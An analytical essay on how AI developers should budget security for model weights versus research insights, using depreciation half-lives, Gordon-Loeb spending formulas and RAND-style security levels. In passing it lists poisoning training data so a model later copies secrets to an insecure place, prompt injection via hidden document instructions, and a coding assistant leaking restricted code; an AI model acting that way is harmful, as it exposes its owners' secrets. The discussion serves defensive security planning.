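Efficiency can rise without any new invention, so the eight-month halving is not a reliable estimate of how fast old methods become obsolete. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The growth comes entirely from using the same methods at a larger scale, where the transformer's advantage over LSTMs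 is greater. Efficiency can therefore grow quickly even when a is very low.

New methods can still reduce the value of old ones without replacing them. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, but multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, so a method that saves half the computing power today may save less once its owner has adopted several others.

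### How much competitors already know

Some developers build better models than others with the same computing power, which suggests that not every useful method spreads within weeks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of the difference in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from computing power, release date, the developer and the individual model. The developer accounted for between 14% and 34% of the differences, depending on which models were included. Microsoft used computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently.

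Differences this large suggest that some know-how stays inside companies, but they don't show how long any one method stayed exclusive. Each developer's figure is an average over the whole period, so a company that kept inventing short-lived secrets could have the same figure as one with a single lasting secret. The figure also includes advantages from better data and from larger models used as teachers, which a thief who took only the training method would not get.

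Efficiency varied almost as much within companies. After allowing for the developer and the release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some companies may have tuned particular models for this kind of test, but the variation is still a reason to doubt that a good method automatically benefits every later model equally.

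Computing power explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance, which seems to imply that secret methods add little. That share may be too high, because the calculation assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. If the most important gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, part of the share attributed to computing power is actually due to methods. The sample also ends in March 2025, too early to include most reasoning models.

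Some innovations may never spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions methods that depend on proprietary data and methods that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software. Competitors are slow to rediscover such methods, but a thief would also struggle to use them, so the theft of a method that stays valuable for a long time doesn't always cause a large loss.

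Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Epoch AI notes that they move in both directions between developers with a lot of computing power and those with less, and that the richest companies often hire researchers away from other laboratories. Fewer seem to move from America to China. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there, and a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A method may therefore reach an American competitor sooner than a Chinese one, in which case its owner would lose more if a Chinese developer stole it.

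Buck and Anders guess that access to one AI company's private information is about as useful as seeing everything that a well-connected outsider will know 2.5 months from now. The company staff they asked gave a similar median answer. Buck and Anders were thinking of information that helps with AI safety, and they hear a lot of industry gossip, so 2.5 months is probably too short for commercial secrets and for competitors without such contacts. But they consider algorithms and architecture historically the least important part of what insiders know, partly because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. They add that distillation may hide how far behind the open models' underlying methods are.

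A developer can also be wrong about what its competitors know. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI mistakenly assumed other companies already knew how to train models to reason. A company that makes this mistake may leave a valuable secret poorly protected. A company may also pay to guard a method because it doesn't realize its competitors already have it.

Secrets have never lasted long in most industries. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of 100 American firms, which found that competitors generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and that the detailed workings of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. The 14 months between OpenAI's early work on reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 would have been unremarkable among these firms.

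If methods leak after a year on average, b is 1 and the half-life is about eight months, even if no better method ever appears. That is no longer than the upper end of the range for weights. The figure may be too long for AI, because Mansfield's firms worked before the internet and in many different industries. It may also be too short, because competitors who have a method's details may still need months before they can use it.

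### Why the average is a poor guide

A hypothetical developer has ten secrets, each initially worth $100 million. Eight have a half-life of three months and two have a half-life of five years, so the average half-life is a little over 14 months. If all ten lost value at that average rate, each would be worth about $31 million after two years. Instead, each of the eight would be worth about $0.4 million and each of the other two about $76 million, so those two would account for 98% of the remaining value. A developer that based its security budget on the average half-life would spend far too much protecting the eight and too little protecting the other two.

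Real lifetimes may vary just as much. If customers can notice a technique in a product and several well-funded competitors are already working on it, it may give an advantage for no longer than the weights of the model that introduced it. A hidden technique that competitors aren't looking for could stay valuable through several model generations, and it deserves more protection if it would also work on a thief's hardware and data.

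The value of new methods is the hardest to judge. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment. Its inventors may discuss it freely for months before a large training run shows its value, and by then many people may know how it works.

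## How an asset's lifetime sets the amount worth spending

To compare weights that lose their value in months with a method that stays useful for years, a developer can estimate what the theft of each would cost today. That cost depends on what the asset earns, how fast it depreciates and how soon a thief can use it. Developers don't publish such figures, so the dollar amounts and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative. The half-lives are within the ranges found in the two preceding sections.

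### From a yearly advantage to a loss

Suppose that an asset gives its owner an advantage worth v0 a year on release day, and that this advantage decays at the rate δ. A theft at time t ends whatever is left of it. To find the present value of the loss, the owner discounts later sums at a yearly rate r. Adding up the lost advantage over every later moment, with s for the time since the theft, gives

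L(t) = ∫ v0 e^(−δ(t + s)) e^(−rs) ds = v0 e^(−δt) ÷ (r + δ).

Let v0 be $1 billion and r be 10%. Weights with a half-life of four months have a δ of 2.08, so their theft on release day costs $1 billion ÷ 2.18, or $0.46 billion. An insight with a half-life of two years has a δ of 0.35, and its theft costs $2.24 billion. Both assets earn the same on release day, but the loss from the insight is almost five times as large because the insight would have kept earning for longer. The discount rate matters much less. Doubling it to 20% reduces the loss by 4% for the weights and 18% for the insight.

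A theft rarely eliminates the owner's whole advantage. In the earlier market example, a thief's copy reduced the owner's share from 25% to 20%, cutting its sales by a fifth. If that owner earned $1 billion a year from the model, v0 would be about $200 million.

Economists have used the same kind of decay to describe other forms of knowledge. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated the rate of decay for patents from the yearly fees that owners paid to keep them in force. An owner will renew a patent only while the year's revenue covers the fee, so the share of patents renewed at each age shows how quickly revenue falls. Data from four European countries in the 1930s gave a δ of 0.25 (range 0.18 to 0.36), or a half-life of about two to four years. A more flexible curve gave almost the same results, so steady exponential decay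 seems to describe the average patent fairly well. AI secrets may well lose value faster because they lack a patent's protection against copying.

### Time to use

A thief needs longer to benefit from a stolen method than from stolen weights. If the time to use is τ, the owner keeps its advantage for that long after the theft. The remaining loss starts later and from a lower level, so

L(t) with delay = L(t) × e^(−(r + δ)τ).

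The table uses one month for weights and nine months for insights. The nine months include time to work out the details of a method and to do a training run.

| Asset | Half-life | Loss if usable at once | Time to use | Loss with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 months | $0.46 billion | 1 month | $0.38 billion |
| Insight | 2 years | $2.24 billion | 9 months | $1.60 billion |
| Insight | 8 months | $0.88 billion | 9 months | $0.37 billion |
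| Insight | 6 months | $0.67 billion | 9 months | $0.22 billion |

The two-year insight is still worth more than four times as much as the weights. With a half-life of six months, it would be worth less than the weights, even though it still outlives them, because most of its value is gone before the thief can use it. The two thefts cost the same when the insight's half-life is about eight months. A method that leaks after a year on average, as Mansfield's firms experienced, has about that half-life, so a typical industrial secret would deserve no more protection than the weights in this example.

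The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the weights have a half-life of six months, an insight needs a half-life of almost 11 months to match them. The yearly values may also differ. An insight with a two-year half-life would match weights with a four-month half-life even if it were worth only $240 million a year, about a quarter of the weights' yearly value. To rank a method against a model, a developer therefore needs rough estimates of the method's yearly value, its half-life and the time a competitor would need to apply it.

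### How much protection the loss justifies

A loss of $460 million doesn't justify spending $460 million on protection. The theft may never happen, and no budget can rule it out. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the best amount for a company that wants the lowest total of security spending and expected losses. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. One of their formulas for that chance is

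p ÷ (αz + 1)^β,

where p is the chance of a theft without extra spending, z is the extra spending, and α and β measure how well the spending works. With α at 0.1 per million dollars and β at 1, the first $10 million halves the chance of theft and the next $10 million reduces it to a third of the original.

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when pαβL ÷ (αz + 1)^(β + 1) equals 1, and solving for z gives the best amount:

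z* = ((pαβL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1) ÷ α.

Gordon and Loeb treated the loss as fixed and considered a single period, although they noted that a real loss would change over time. The simplest way to apply their formula to an ageing asset is to repeat the calculation each quarter with the current value of L(t). Suppose p is 10% a quarter, or about a one-in-three chance of theft over a year. On release day, the formula then justifies spending $11.4 million a quarter to protect the weights. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, recommends reaching such a figure by considering one million dollars at a time. The eleventh million would save about $1.09 million in expected losses and the twelfth about $0.99 million, so the developer should stop after the eleventh.

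The table sets τ to zero for both assets.

| Time since release | Loss from stolen weights | Quarterly spending on weights | Loss from stolen insight | Quarterly spending on insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $459 million | $11.4 million | $2,239 million | $37.3 million |
| 3 months | $273 million | $6.5 million | $2,053 million | $35.3 million |
| 6 months | $162 million | $2.7 million | $1,883 million | $33.4 million |
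| 9 months | $96 million | nothing | $1,727 million | $31.6 million |
| 2 years | $7 million | nothing | $1,120 million | $23.5 million |

Extra spending on an asset should stop when pαβL(t) falls to 1, because below that point even the first extra dollar saves less than a dollar. In this example, that happens when the loss L(t) falls to $100 million, which takes 8.8 months for the weights and nine years for the insight. The stopping time is ln(pαβL(0)) ÷ δ. Doubling an asset's initial value extends this time by only one half-life, which is four months for the weights.

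Before the stopping time, αz* + 1, the factor by which spending reduces the chance of theft, falls at the rate δ ÷ (β + 1). When β is 1, this is half the rate at which the asset's value falls, so protection should weaken more slowly than value. Spending also falls more slowly than value while pαL is above 4, but afterwards it falls faster until it reaches zero. For the insight, pαL stays above 4 for about five years. The insight's value halves in two years, but the spending it justifies falls by only 37%. For the weights, pαL drops below 4 within a month of release.

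Gordon and Loeb also found that, with this formula and another they tested, the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by the chance of theft. When β is 1, the limit is 25%. On release day, the best amount for the weights is very close to 25% of their expected loss of $45.9 million, while the best amount for the insight is only 17% of its expected loss of $224 million. Spending in proportion to value would therefore give the insight too large a share of the budget, because it is worth almost five times as much as the weights but the best amount to spend on it is only about three times as large.

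*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) finds the same cut-off in a model of companies that use AI in their business. Deploying AI more widely gives attackers more ways in, and a more capable system can do more damage because the company has usually given it more access. With D for the extent of deployment, θ for the system's capability and λ for the severity of a breach, the company should spend nothing on AI-specific security if λθ is 1 or less, and D(√(λθ) − 1) otherwise. This is Gordon and Loeb's formula with p and β equal to 1 and α equal to 1 ÷ D, so λθ takes the place of pαβL.

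Progress in AI moves the two kinds of company across this threshold in opposite directions. A company that adopts a better system has more to lose and may have to start spending on extra security, while a developer whose model has fallen behind has less to lose from its theft and may be able to stop. Both still need ordinary security, which Choi leaves out of the calculation and Gordon and Loeb assume is already in place.

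The timetable also depends on value falling smoothly. Suppose instead that the weights keep their full value until a competitor's release wipes it out, and that this release is equally likely at any time and takes 5.8 months on average. The loss is again $459 million on the day the model is released, but it stays at that level until the competitor's release, so the developer should spend $11.4 million every quarter until then and nothing afterwards. Real models probably lose value in both ways, so a budget that falls on a fixed schedule could leave a model underprotected while it is still ahead of its competitors.

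### Assets that someone may steal later anyway

The calculation so far holds only if preventing a theft removes the danger for good, but a thief who fails this quarter may succeed in the next. Preventing a theft now therefore saves L(t) minus the expected future cost of protecting the asset and possibly losing it. The developer should use that difference instead of L(t) in the spending formula.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose that the developer spends nothing extra in later quarters, and that the chance of theft stays constant at a yearly rate h. The expected loss from a later theft is then L(t) × h ÷ (r + δ + h). Subtracting it from L(t) leaves

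saving = v0 e^(−δt) ÷ (r + δ + h).

The theft rate h has the same effect as faster depreciation, because prevention keeps the advantage only until the next successful theft. A 10% chance each quarter corresponds to an h of 0.42. At that rate, preventing a theft on release day saves $385 million instead of $459 million for the weights, and $1.15 billion instead of $2.24 billion for the insight. The insight's figure falls much more because most of its value lies further in the future, when someone may already have stolen it.

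With these savings, the best spending on release day is $9.6 million a quarter for the weights and $24.0 million for the insight. These are lower limits because a developer that expects to protect the asset sensibly in later quarters faces a smaller future cost than one that plans to do nothing, so preventing a theft now saves it more. The right amount is therefore between $9.6 million and $11.4 million for the weights and between $24.0 million and $37.3 million for the insight.

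A long life adds much less value when theft rates are higher. If an asset without extra protection would last only three months on average before being stolen, preventing one theft would save $162 million for the weights and $225 million for the insight. The saving for the insight would then be 1.4 times the saving for the weights, down from almost five times. A large budget for protecting a long-lived method therefore makes sense only if the developer can keep the method secret for much of its life. A few months of strong protection followed by neglect would waste most of the money.

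### Attackers who weigh costs and gains

Gordon and Loeb held the likelihood of an attack constant, but thieves may lose interest as an asset ages or becomes harder to steal. Two later models include an attacker who responds to the defender's choices. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a small change in the system's vulnerability can make the defender's best spending jump from nothing to an all-out effort, in some cases as high as the whole potential loss. Over a wide range of vulnerabilities, Gordon and Loeb's formula gives too low a figure.

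Such a jump can happen with the weights from the earlier example. Suppose that an attempt costs the attacker $10 million, the top of RAND's range for an OC4 operation, and that the thief gains as much from a successful theft as the owner loses. Assume also that the attacker knows how strong the defences are and does not try if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is less than $10 million.

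On release day, deterring the attack would cost the developer $35.9 million a quarter. The earlier rule is better because it costs $32.8 million in total ($11.4 million of spending and $21.4 million of expected loss). Three months later, deterrence costs $17.3 million and the earlier rule costs $23.0 million in total, so the developer should switch to deterrence. Its spending rises by about half even though the weights have lost 41% of their value, because the thief's gain has fallen far enough to make deterrence the cheaper option. After 8.8 months, the attack is no longer worth $10 million even without extra defences, and the spending can stop.

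This reasoning holds only if the attacker knows roughly how good the defences are and wants the weights for their commercial value. A developer can't count on either. Attackers who underestimate the defences will try anyway, and an intelligence agency may continue an operation that no business would consider worthwhile.

Defenders can spend on limiting the consequences of attacks as well as on preventing them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems in use, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. The defender can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do, or to repair them faster after an attack. Depending on the costs, it is best to fund both, only one or neither. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it less likely. That helps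 when an attacker has taken control of an assistant, but repairing the weakness that let a thief in doesn't recover a copied file. Faster repair may still stop a copy in progress or prevent another theft.

### Fixed costs, lasting defences and other people's losses

The spending formula assumes that a developer can buy any amount of protection and cancel it at the end of the quarter, but Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that security often comes in larger pieces. Suppose a special protection programme for the weights has a fixed cost of $5 million a quarter, on top of the variable spending. The best variable spending yields a net benefit of $13.0 million on release day but only $4.2 million three months later, which no longer covers the fixed cost. The programme therefore stops being worthwhile after 2.6 months instead of 8.8. For the insight, the same fixed cost shortens the period from nine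 years to just under six. Fixed costs shorten the protection period proportionally much more for assets that lose value quickly.

Other defences last for years. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extstends Gordon and Loeb's one-period model to equipment, software and skills that wear out gradually. Keeping a dollar's worth of such defences for a year costs r + w, where w is the rate at which they wear out. If r is 10% and w is 30%, the yearly cost is 40 cents instead of a dollar, so a company should own more protection than it would under Gordon and Loeb's model.

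Krutilla and colleagues keep the value of the protected asset constant, so only the defences depreciate in their analysis. Frontier weights lose value too. In the example, the protection factor αz* + 1 for the weights should fall at a rate of about 1.04 a year, more than three times as fast as defences with a w of 0.3 wear out. A developer that bought such defences for one model would soon have more protection than the model justified. The full cost would make sense only if the defences could later protect something else, such as the next model. Gordon and Loeb don't deal with investments that protect several assets at once.

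L also leaves out the public's losses from a theft. If other people's expected losses are more than about 1.7 times the company's own, the 37% limit on socially worthwhile spending exceeds the company's entire expected loss. If those outside losses don't fall as the model ages, the stopping time calculated from the model's commercial value is too early. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assume a risk-neutral company, which treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Most companies would pay more to avoid the 1% chance, and a government probably should too.

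The values of p and α are also hard to estimate, and using the same α for weights and insights is a simplification, because what staff know may be harder to protect than a file. Gordon and Loeb's other formula for the chance of a breach, v^(αz + 1), where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, shows why this difference could matter. Under this formula, information that is already very exposed is extremely expensive to protect, so the best budget rises with v at first and then falls back to zero. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending pays only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. They also describe a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many employees and business contacts may know about the plan that even modest secrecy would cost more than it saves.

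## Whether research methods can be protected at a reasonable cost

Under the spending formula, a method with a two-year half-life justified spending $37 million a quarter, but this result depends on the assumption that the first $10 million would halve the chance of theft. If halving it costs much more, even a long-lived method may justify little or no extra spending.

### Ideas first or weights first

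In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that research methods need protection years before model weights do. He worried most about the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and those weights didn't exist yet in 2024. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China. But researchers were already developing the methods AGI would need, and nobody can make a leaked method secret again. He expected the most important methods to reach China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

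Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods raise computing efficiency about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, stealing two years of secrets would help China as much as a tenfold larger cluster of linked chips for training models, and stealing four years of secrets would help as much as a hundredfold larger one. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold.

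At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead in methods. The gap between American and Chinese models averages seven months, which is worth only as much as doubling the size of a cluster. He could still be right, because leaks may be one reason the gap is so short.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) for concentrating on protecting weights rather than research insights. He points out that hardly anyone, even among the developer's own researchers, needs direct access to a model's enormous weight file. A data centre can limit how fast data leaves the building and require several people to approve any transfer of weights, while staff and customers go on using the model. But anyone can remember an insight and pass it on in a sentence or two, and Brundage suspects that protecting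 a large fraction of a developer's secrets would cost too much.

Much of the burden of protecting research methods would be slower research. When a company divides information among separate groups, fewer people work on each problem. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the non-citizens American developers depend on. Brundage warns that the most extreme measures could eliminate the advantage they are supposed to protect.

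Aschenbrenner agrees that a short conversation can give away a key idea, but he doesn't think this makes secrecy hopeless. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is encouraging, but firms that lost their secrets may no longer be around to serve as examples, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

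He also accepts that security will slow research, and argues that keeping a national lead while working at 90% of full speed is better than losing the whole lead to theft. This compares perfect security with no security, but a developer could also slow its research by 10% and still lose half its secrets.

Brundage concedes that some secrets probably deserve protection for a time. He was mainly asking which large joint project governments and companies should fund, and a single developer with one valuable secret may reach a different answer. The remaining dispute is over how many people have to know a secret and how much it costs to keep others from learning it.

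### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on both questions. Ten specialists attended their workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten more contributed separately. The resulting list contains 44 routes of attack, of which 38 also appear in RAND's study of weights. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
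- looking over someone's shoulder
- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

Most of these routes would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they could be enough to capture a diagram on a whiteboard.

The specialists rated weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker to exploit. Even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit an exposed password, a badly configured system or a talkative former employee. They thought tampering with hardware before delivery would be much harder for the two weakest classes. Only three of the 20 specialists were experts in attacks that work through people, so the concern about staff probably wasn't limited to those experts.

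These ratings measure agreement among specialists more than risk. Each specialist said whether an attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. A high score means that most specialists thought the attack was possible. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed or how much a thief would learn from it.

AI tools can leak insights too. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a project that the user isn't allowed to see. The company then has to either restrict the assistant, which makes it less useful, or accept that information can get past its internal barriers.

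The small size of insights makes all these leaks harder to stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, compares stealing 1 kilobyte of insights a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. Dean says the insights need around a million times less bandwidth, but the correct ratio is two billion. A kilobyte holds about 170 words of plain text. Dean chose that amount because it is a tenth of what he defines as the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month, not because he measured a real secret.

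A ratio of a million would be about right for a complete training system, since 50,000 lines of code of 40 characters each take up 2 megabytes. If a data centre allowed only 2 terabytes to leave each month, a thief would need a month to steal the weights but less than three seconds to steal the training system. A limit on outgoing data therefore helps protect weights but does almost nothing to protect insights, whichever ratio is correct.

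Limiting the number of people who know an insight is more promising. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer have broad access to its insights. He assumes that 0.5% of them are spies or leaking under pressure, roughly the share he gives for the Manhattan Project's most important staff. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the leading companies have access, but he thinks only dozens at any one company need the key details of a given breakthrough.

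If each of n people has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.995^n. That is 99% for 1,000 people, 63% for 200 and 22% for 50. If only 50 people had access, attackers would concentrate on them, which would raise each person's chance of leaking, but the developer could also vet them more carefully. Dean expects a capable state to have at least one source even among 200 closely watched employees.

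The specialists at RAND's workshop agreed on the same remedy, compartmentalisation, in which each person sees only the part of the research they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the main principle of their security levels for insights.

### What secrecy costs researchers

Levels 1 and 2 require little more than ordinary good practice, while the higher levels change how people work. At level 2, a developer shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, trains its staff in security and follows a set procedure when someone leaves.

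| Level | Examples of rules for staff | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No personal devices or removable storage for AI research; limits on copying text and capturing screens; lists of who may see each project; monitoring and spot checks | Noticeable constraints, but within the range of what defence contractors accept |
| 4 | Two or more people to open the most sensitive material; remote work only from approved places; duty to report relationships; checks on publications and social media; strict rules on foreign travel | Isolated networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, regular replacement of hardware |
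| 5 | No remote work on insights; security clearance or its equivalent; nobody in more than one top compartment; travel restrictions; living quarters on site | Fully disconnected, guarded facilities; no exceptions to the rules, even when systems fail |

The level 5 rule against working in more than one top compartment is especially restrictive for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. A developer that followed it strictly might prevent its staff from making new discoveries.

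Opinions at the workshop differed most over measures that would reduce productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, specialists on both sides generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the lost productivity. Most of those with intelligence experience considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

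More security expertise alone won't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what a particular insight is worth to a particular company.

### When protection becomes too hard to buy

In the spending formula, α measures how much protection each dollar buys, so varying it shows how much the difficulty of protection matters. The table changes only α. The insight's loss stays at $2.24 billion, the chance of theft at 10% a quarter and β at 1, as in the previous section.

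| α per $1 million | Cost of halving the chance of theft | Best quarterly spending | Remaining chance of theft | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10 million | $37 million | 2.1% | $139 million |
| 0.02 | $50 million | $56 million | 4.7% | $62 million |
| 0.005 | $200 million | $12 million | 9.5% | $0.7 million |
| 0.004 | $250 million | nothing | 10% | nothing |

As protection becomes harder, the best budget first rises and then falls to zero. It rises at first because the developer has to spend more to get a worthwhile reduction in risk. It peaks at about $56 million when α falls to 4 ÷ (pL), or 0.018, and reaches zero when α falls to 1 ÷ (pL), or 0.0045. The net benefit falls throughout, so a large budget can mean that protection is difficult rather than effective.

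Aschenbrenner's view implies a high α for insights that only dozens of people know in detail, while Brundage's implies a low α for most insights. Even if Brundage is right that insights are harder to protect, protecting weights isn't necessarily the better investment. If α is 0.1 for the weights in the earlier example, the best protection for them has a net benefit of $13 million a quarter on release day. Protecting the insight yields more than that as long as its α is above about 0.008. Protecting the weights would therefore be the better investment only if a dollar bought more than about 13 times as much protection for them as for the insight.

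The advantage is smaller if the insight will probably leak later anyway. If preventing one theft saves only $1.15 billion, as estimated earlier, extra spending stops being worthwhile when α falls below 0.009 instead of 0.0045. Spending on secrets that are hard to keep is therefore less worthwhile, because each dollar buys less protection and the protection lasts for less time.

These figures leave out the cost of slower research. If secrecy keeps the insight from some staff who could have used it, and its yearly advantage of $1 billion falls by 10%, the owner loses $25 million a quarter whether or not a thief appears. Protection is still worthwhile with α at 0.1 or 0.02, but at 0.005 the cost is far greater than the benefit. A 25% reduction would cost $62.5 million a quarter and wipe out the whole benefit at an α of 0.02. A smaller advantage would also leave less to steal, so the benefit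 of protection would be smaller than the table shows.

Controls that slow down the whole company are much harder to justify. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's launch, or about $3.75 billion a quarter. If lost research time is worth what the company paid for it, slowing all research by 1% costs about $37 million a quarter, as much as the best amount to spend directly on protecting the insight when α is 0.1. A 4% slowdown costs $150 million, more than the net benefit of protecting the insight. In a close race, the lost time may be worth more than the company paid for it.

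A single insight worth $1 billion a year therefore can't justify rules that slow everyone's research by 4%. Such rules could make sense if they protected several insights of similar value. A developer with only one or two such insights would do better to restrict only the few people who work with them.

### What developers have promised

The leading developers have published more specific commitments on protecting model weights than on protecting insights. The safeguards against catastrophic misuse in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refer to the theft of model weights. If AI could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic declines to commit to following this recommendation alone.

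Anthropic's plan for the case in which AI automates research includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Those logs could help protect research insights as well as model weights. Anthropic regards some of its methods as sensitive, since it says it may redact details of training methods from its published risk reports.

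OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data among the critical assets that its security programme protects. It describes specific measures for unreleased weights, including encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Several of these measures would also help protect code or documents that contain a research insight, but they can't stop an employee from describing the insight to a friend.

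OpenAI's commitments may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had asked the company to state which attackers it planned to withstand. Without such a statement, outsiders can't compare a list of security measures with RAND's levels.

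Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has its own scale of security levels, from 0 to 4. According to Aschenbrenner, the company acknowledged in 2024 that it was at level 0, which he described as only the most basic measures. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so that acknowledgment is weak evidence of how secure the company is today.

These policies deal mainly with catastrophic harm, and stolen weights can enable such harm immediately. A developer also has commercial reasons to protect its methods and may do more to protect them than it publicly promises.

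### Choosing which insights to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that developers consider characteristics such as an insight's shelf life, how many people need it and whether outsiders can detect it. Combined with the spending formula, these imply that special protection is worth paying for only if an insight should stay valuable for years, few people need to know it and the product doesn't reveal it. A long shelf life makes the potential loss larger. When few people need the insight, each dollar of protection is more effective and protection disrupts research less. If customers can see how a product works, competitors will soon copy it anyway.

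The rule excludes some of the most valuable insights. For example, a developer could hardly have hidden the transformer from the engineers who build its models, and one of them could explain the main idea in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A developer that chooses what to protect by value alone may spend a lot of money on secrets it can't keep.

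Sometimes the details of a method are worth protecting even when the general idea is not. Once OpenAI released o1, competitors could see that training a model to reason at length worked well, but they still had to find out how to do it. OpenAI then had little reason to hide the idea from its own staff, but it might still have gained from restricting the training details to the people who needed them.

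Level 2 is cheap enough to use for nearly all of a developer's insights. The few that pass the test may justify level 3, if the stricter rules apply mainly to the people who work with those insights. Levels 4 and 5 restrict travel, personal contacts and daily work so heavily that one insight's commercial value would rarely justify them. A government that feared losing a strategic lead might still want this protection, and it would probably have to help the developer provide it.

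## Why the weeks around a release carry the most risk

The chance of theft changes as a model moves from a research cluster to public service, although the earlier calculations assumed a constant 10% every quarter, or about 3.5% a month. The chance may be highest in months when a theft would cause a smaller loss. A developer can find the most dangerous period by multiplying each month's chance of theft by the loss a theft would cause that month.

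### Expected loss month by month

Before release, a model has its whole competitive life ahead of it. In the earlier example, the theft of weights with a half-life of four months would cost their owner $459 million on release day. A theft three months before release would cost only 2% or 3% less, because of discounting. It could cost more if the thief has time to offer the model to customers before the owner does. After release, the loss falls by 16% a month.

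The chance of theft depends on how many people, machines and partner companies can reach the weights, how many outsiders know the model is worth stealing, and how strong the defences are. The table compares two invented timelines. In the "closed" one, a small group works on the model in isolation, and the number of copies grows after release as the developer adds servers. In the "exposed" one, many researchers use the model before release, rumours about its abilities spread, and the developer finishes strengthening its security only around the launch. Each row covers the month that starts at the time shown, and the table leaves out the small discount before release.

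| Start of month | Loss from a theft | Chance (closed) | Expected loss (closed) | Chance (exposed) | Expected loss (exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | $459 million | 1% | $4.6 million | 2% | $9.2 million |
| 2 months before | $459 million | 1% | $4.6 million | 3% | $13.8 million |
| 1 month before | $459 million | 1% | $4.6 million | 5% | $22.9 million |
| Release | $459 million | 3% | $13.8 million | 4% | $18.4 million |
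| 1 month after | $386 million | 4% | $15.4 million | 3% | $11.6 million |
| 2 months after | $324 million | 5% | $16.2 million | 3% | $9.7 million |
| 3 months after | $273 million | 5% | $13.6 million | 3% | $8.2 million |
| 6 months after | $162 million | 5% | $8.1 million | 3% | $4.9 million |
| 9 months after | $96 million | 5% | $4.8 million | 3% | $2.9 million |

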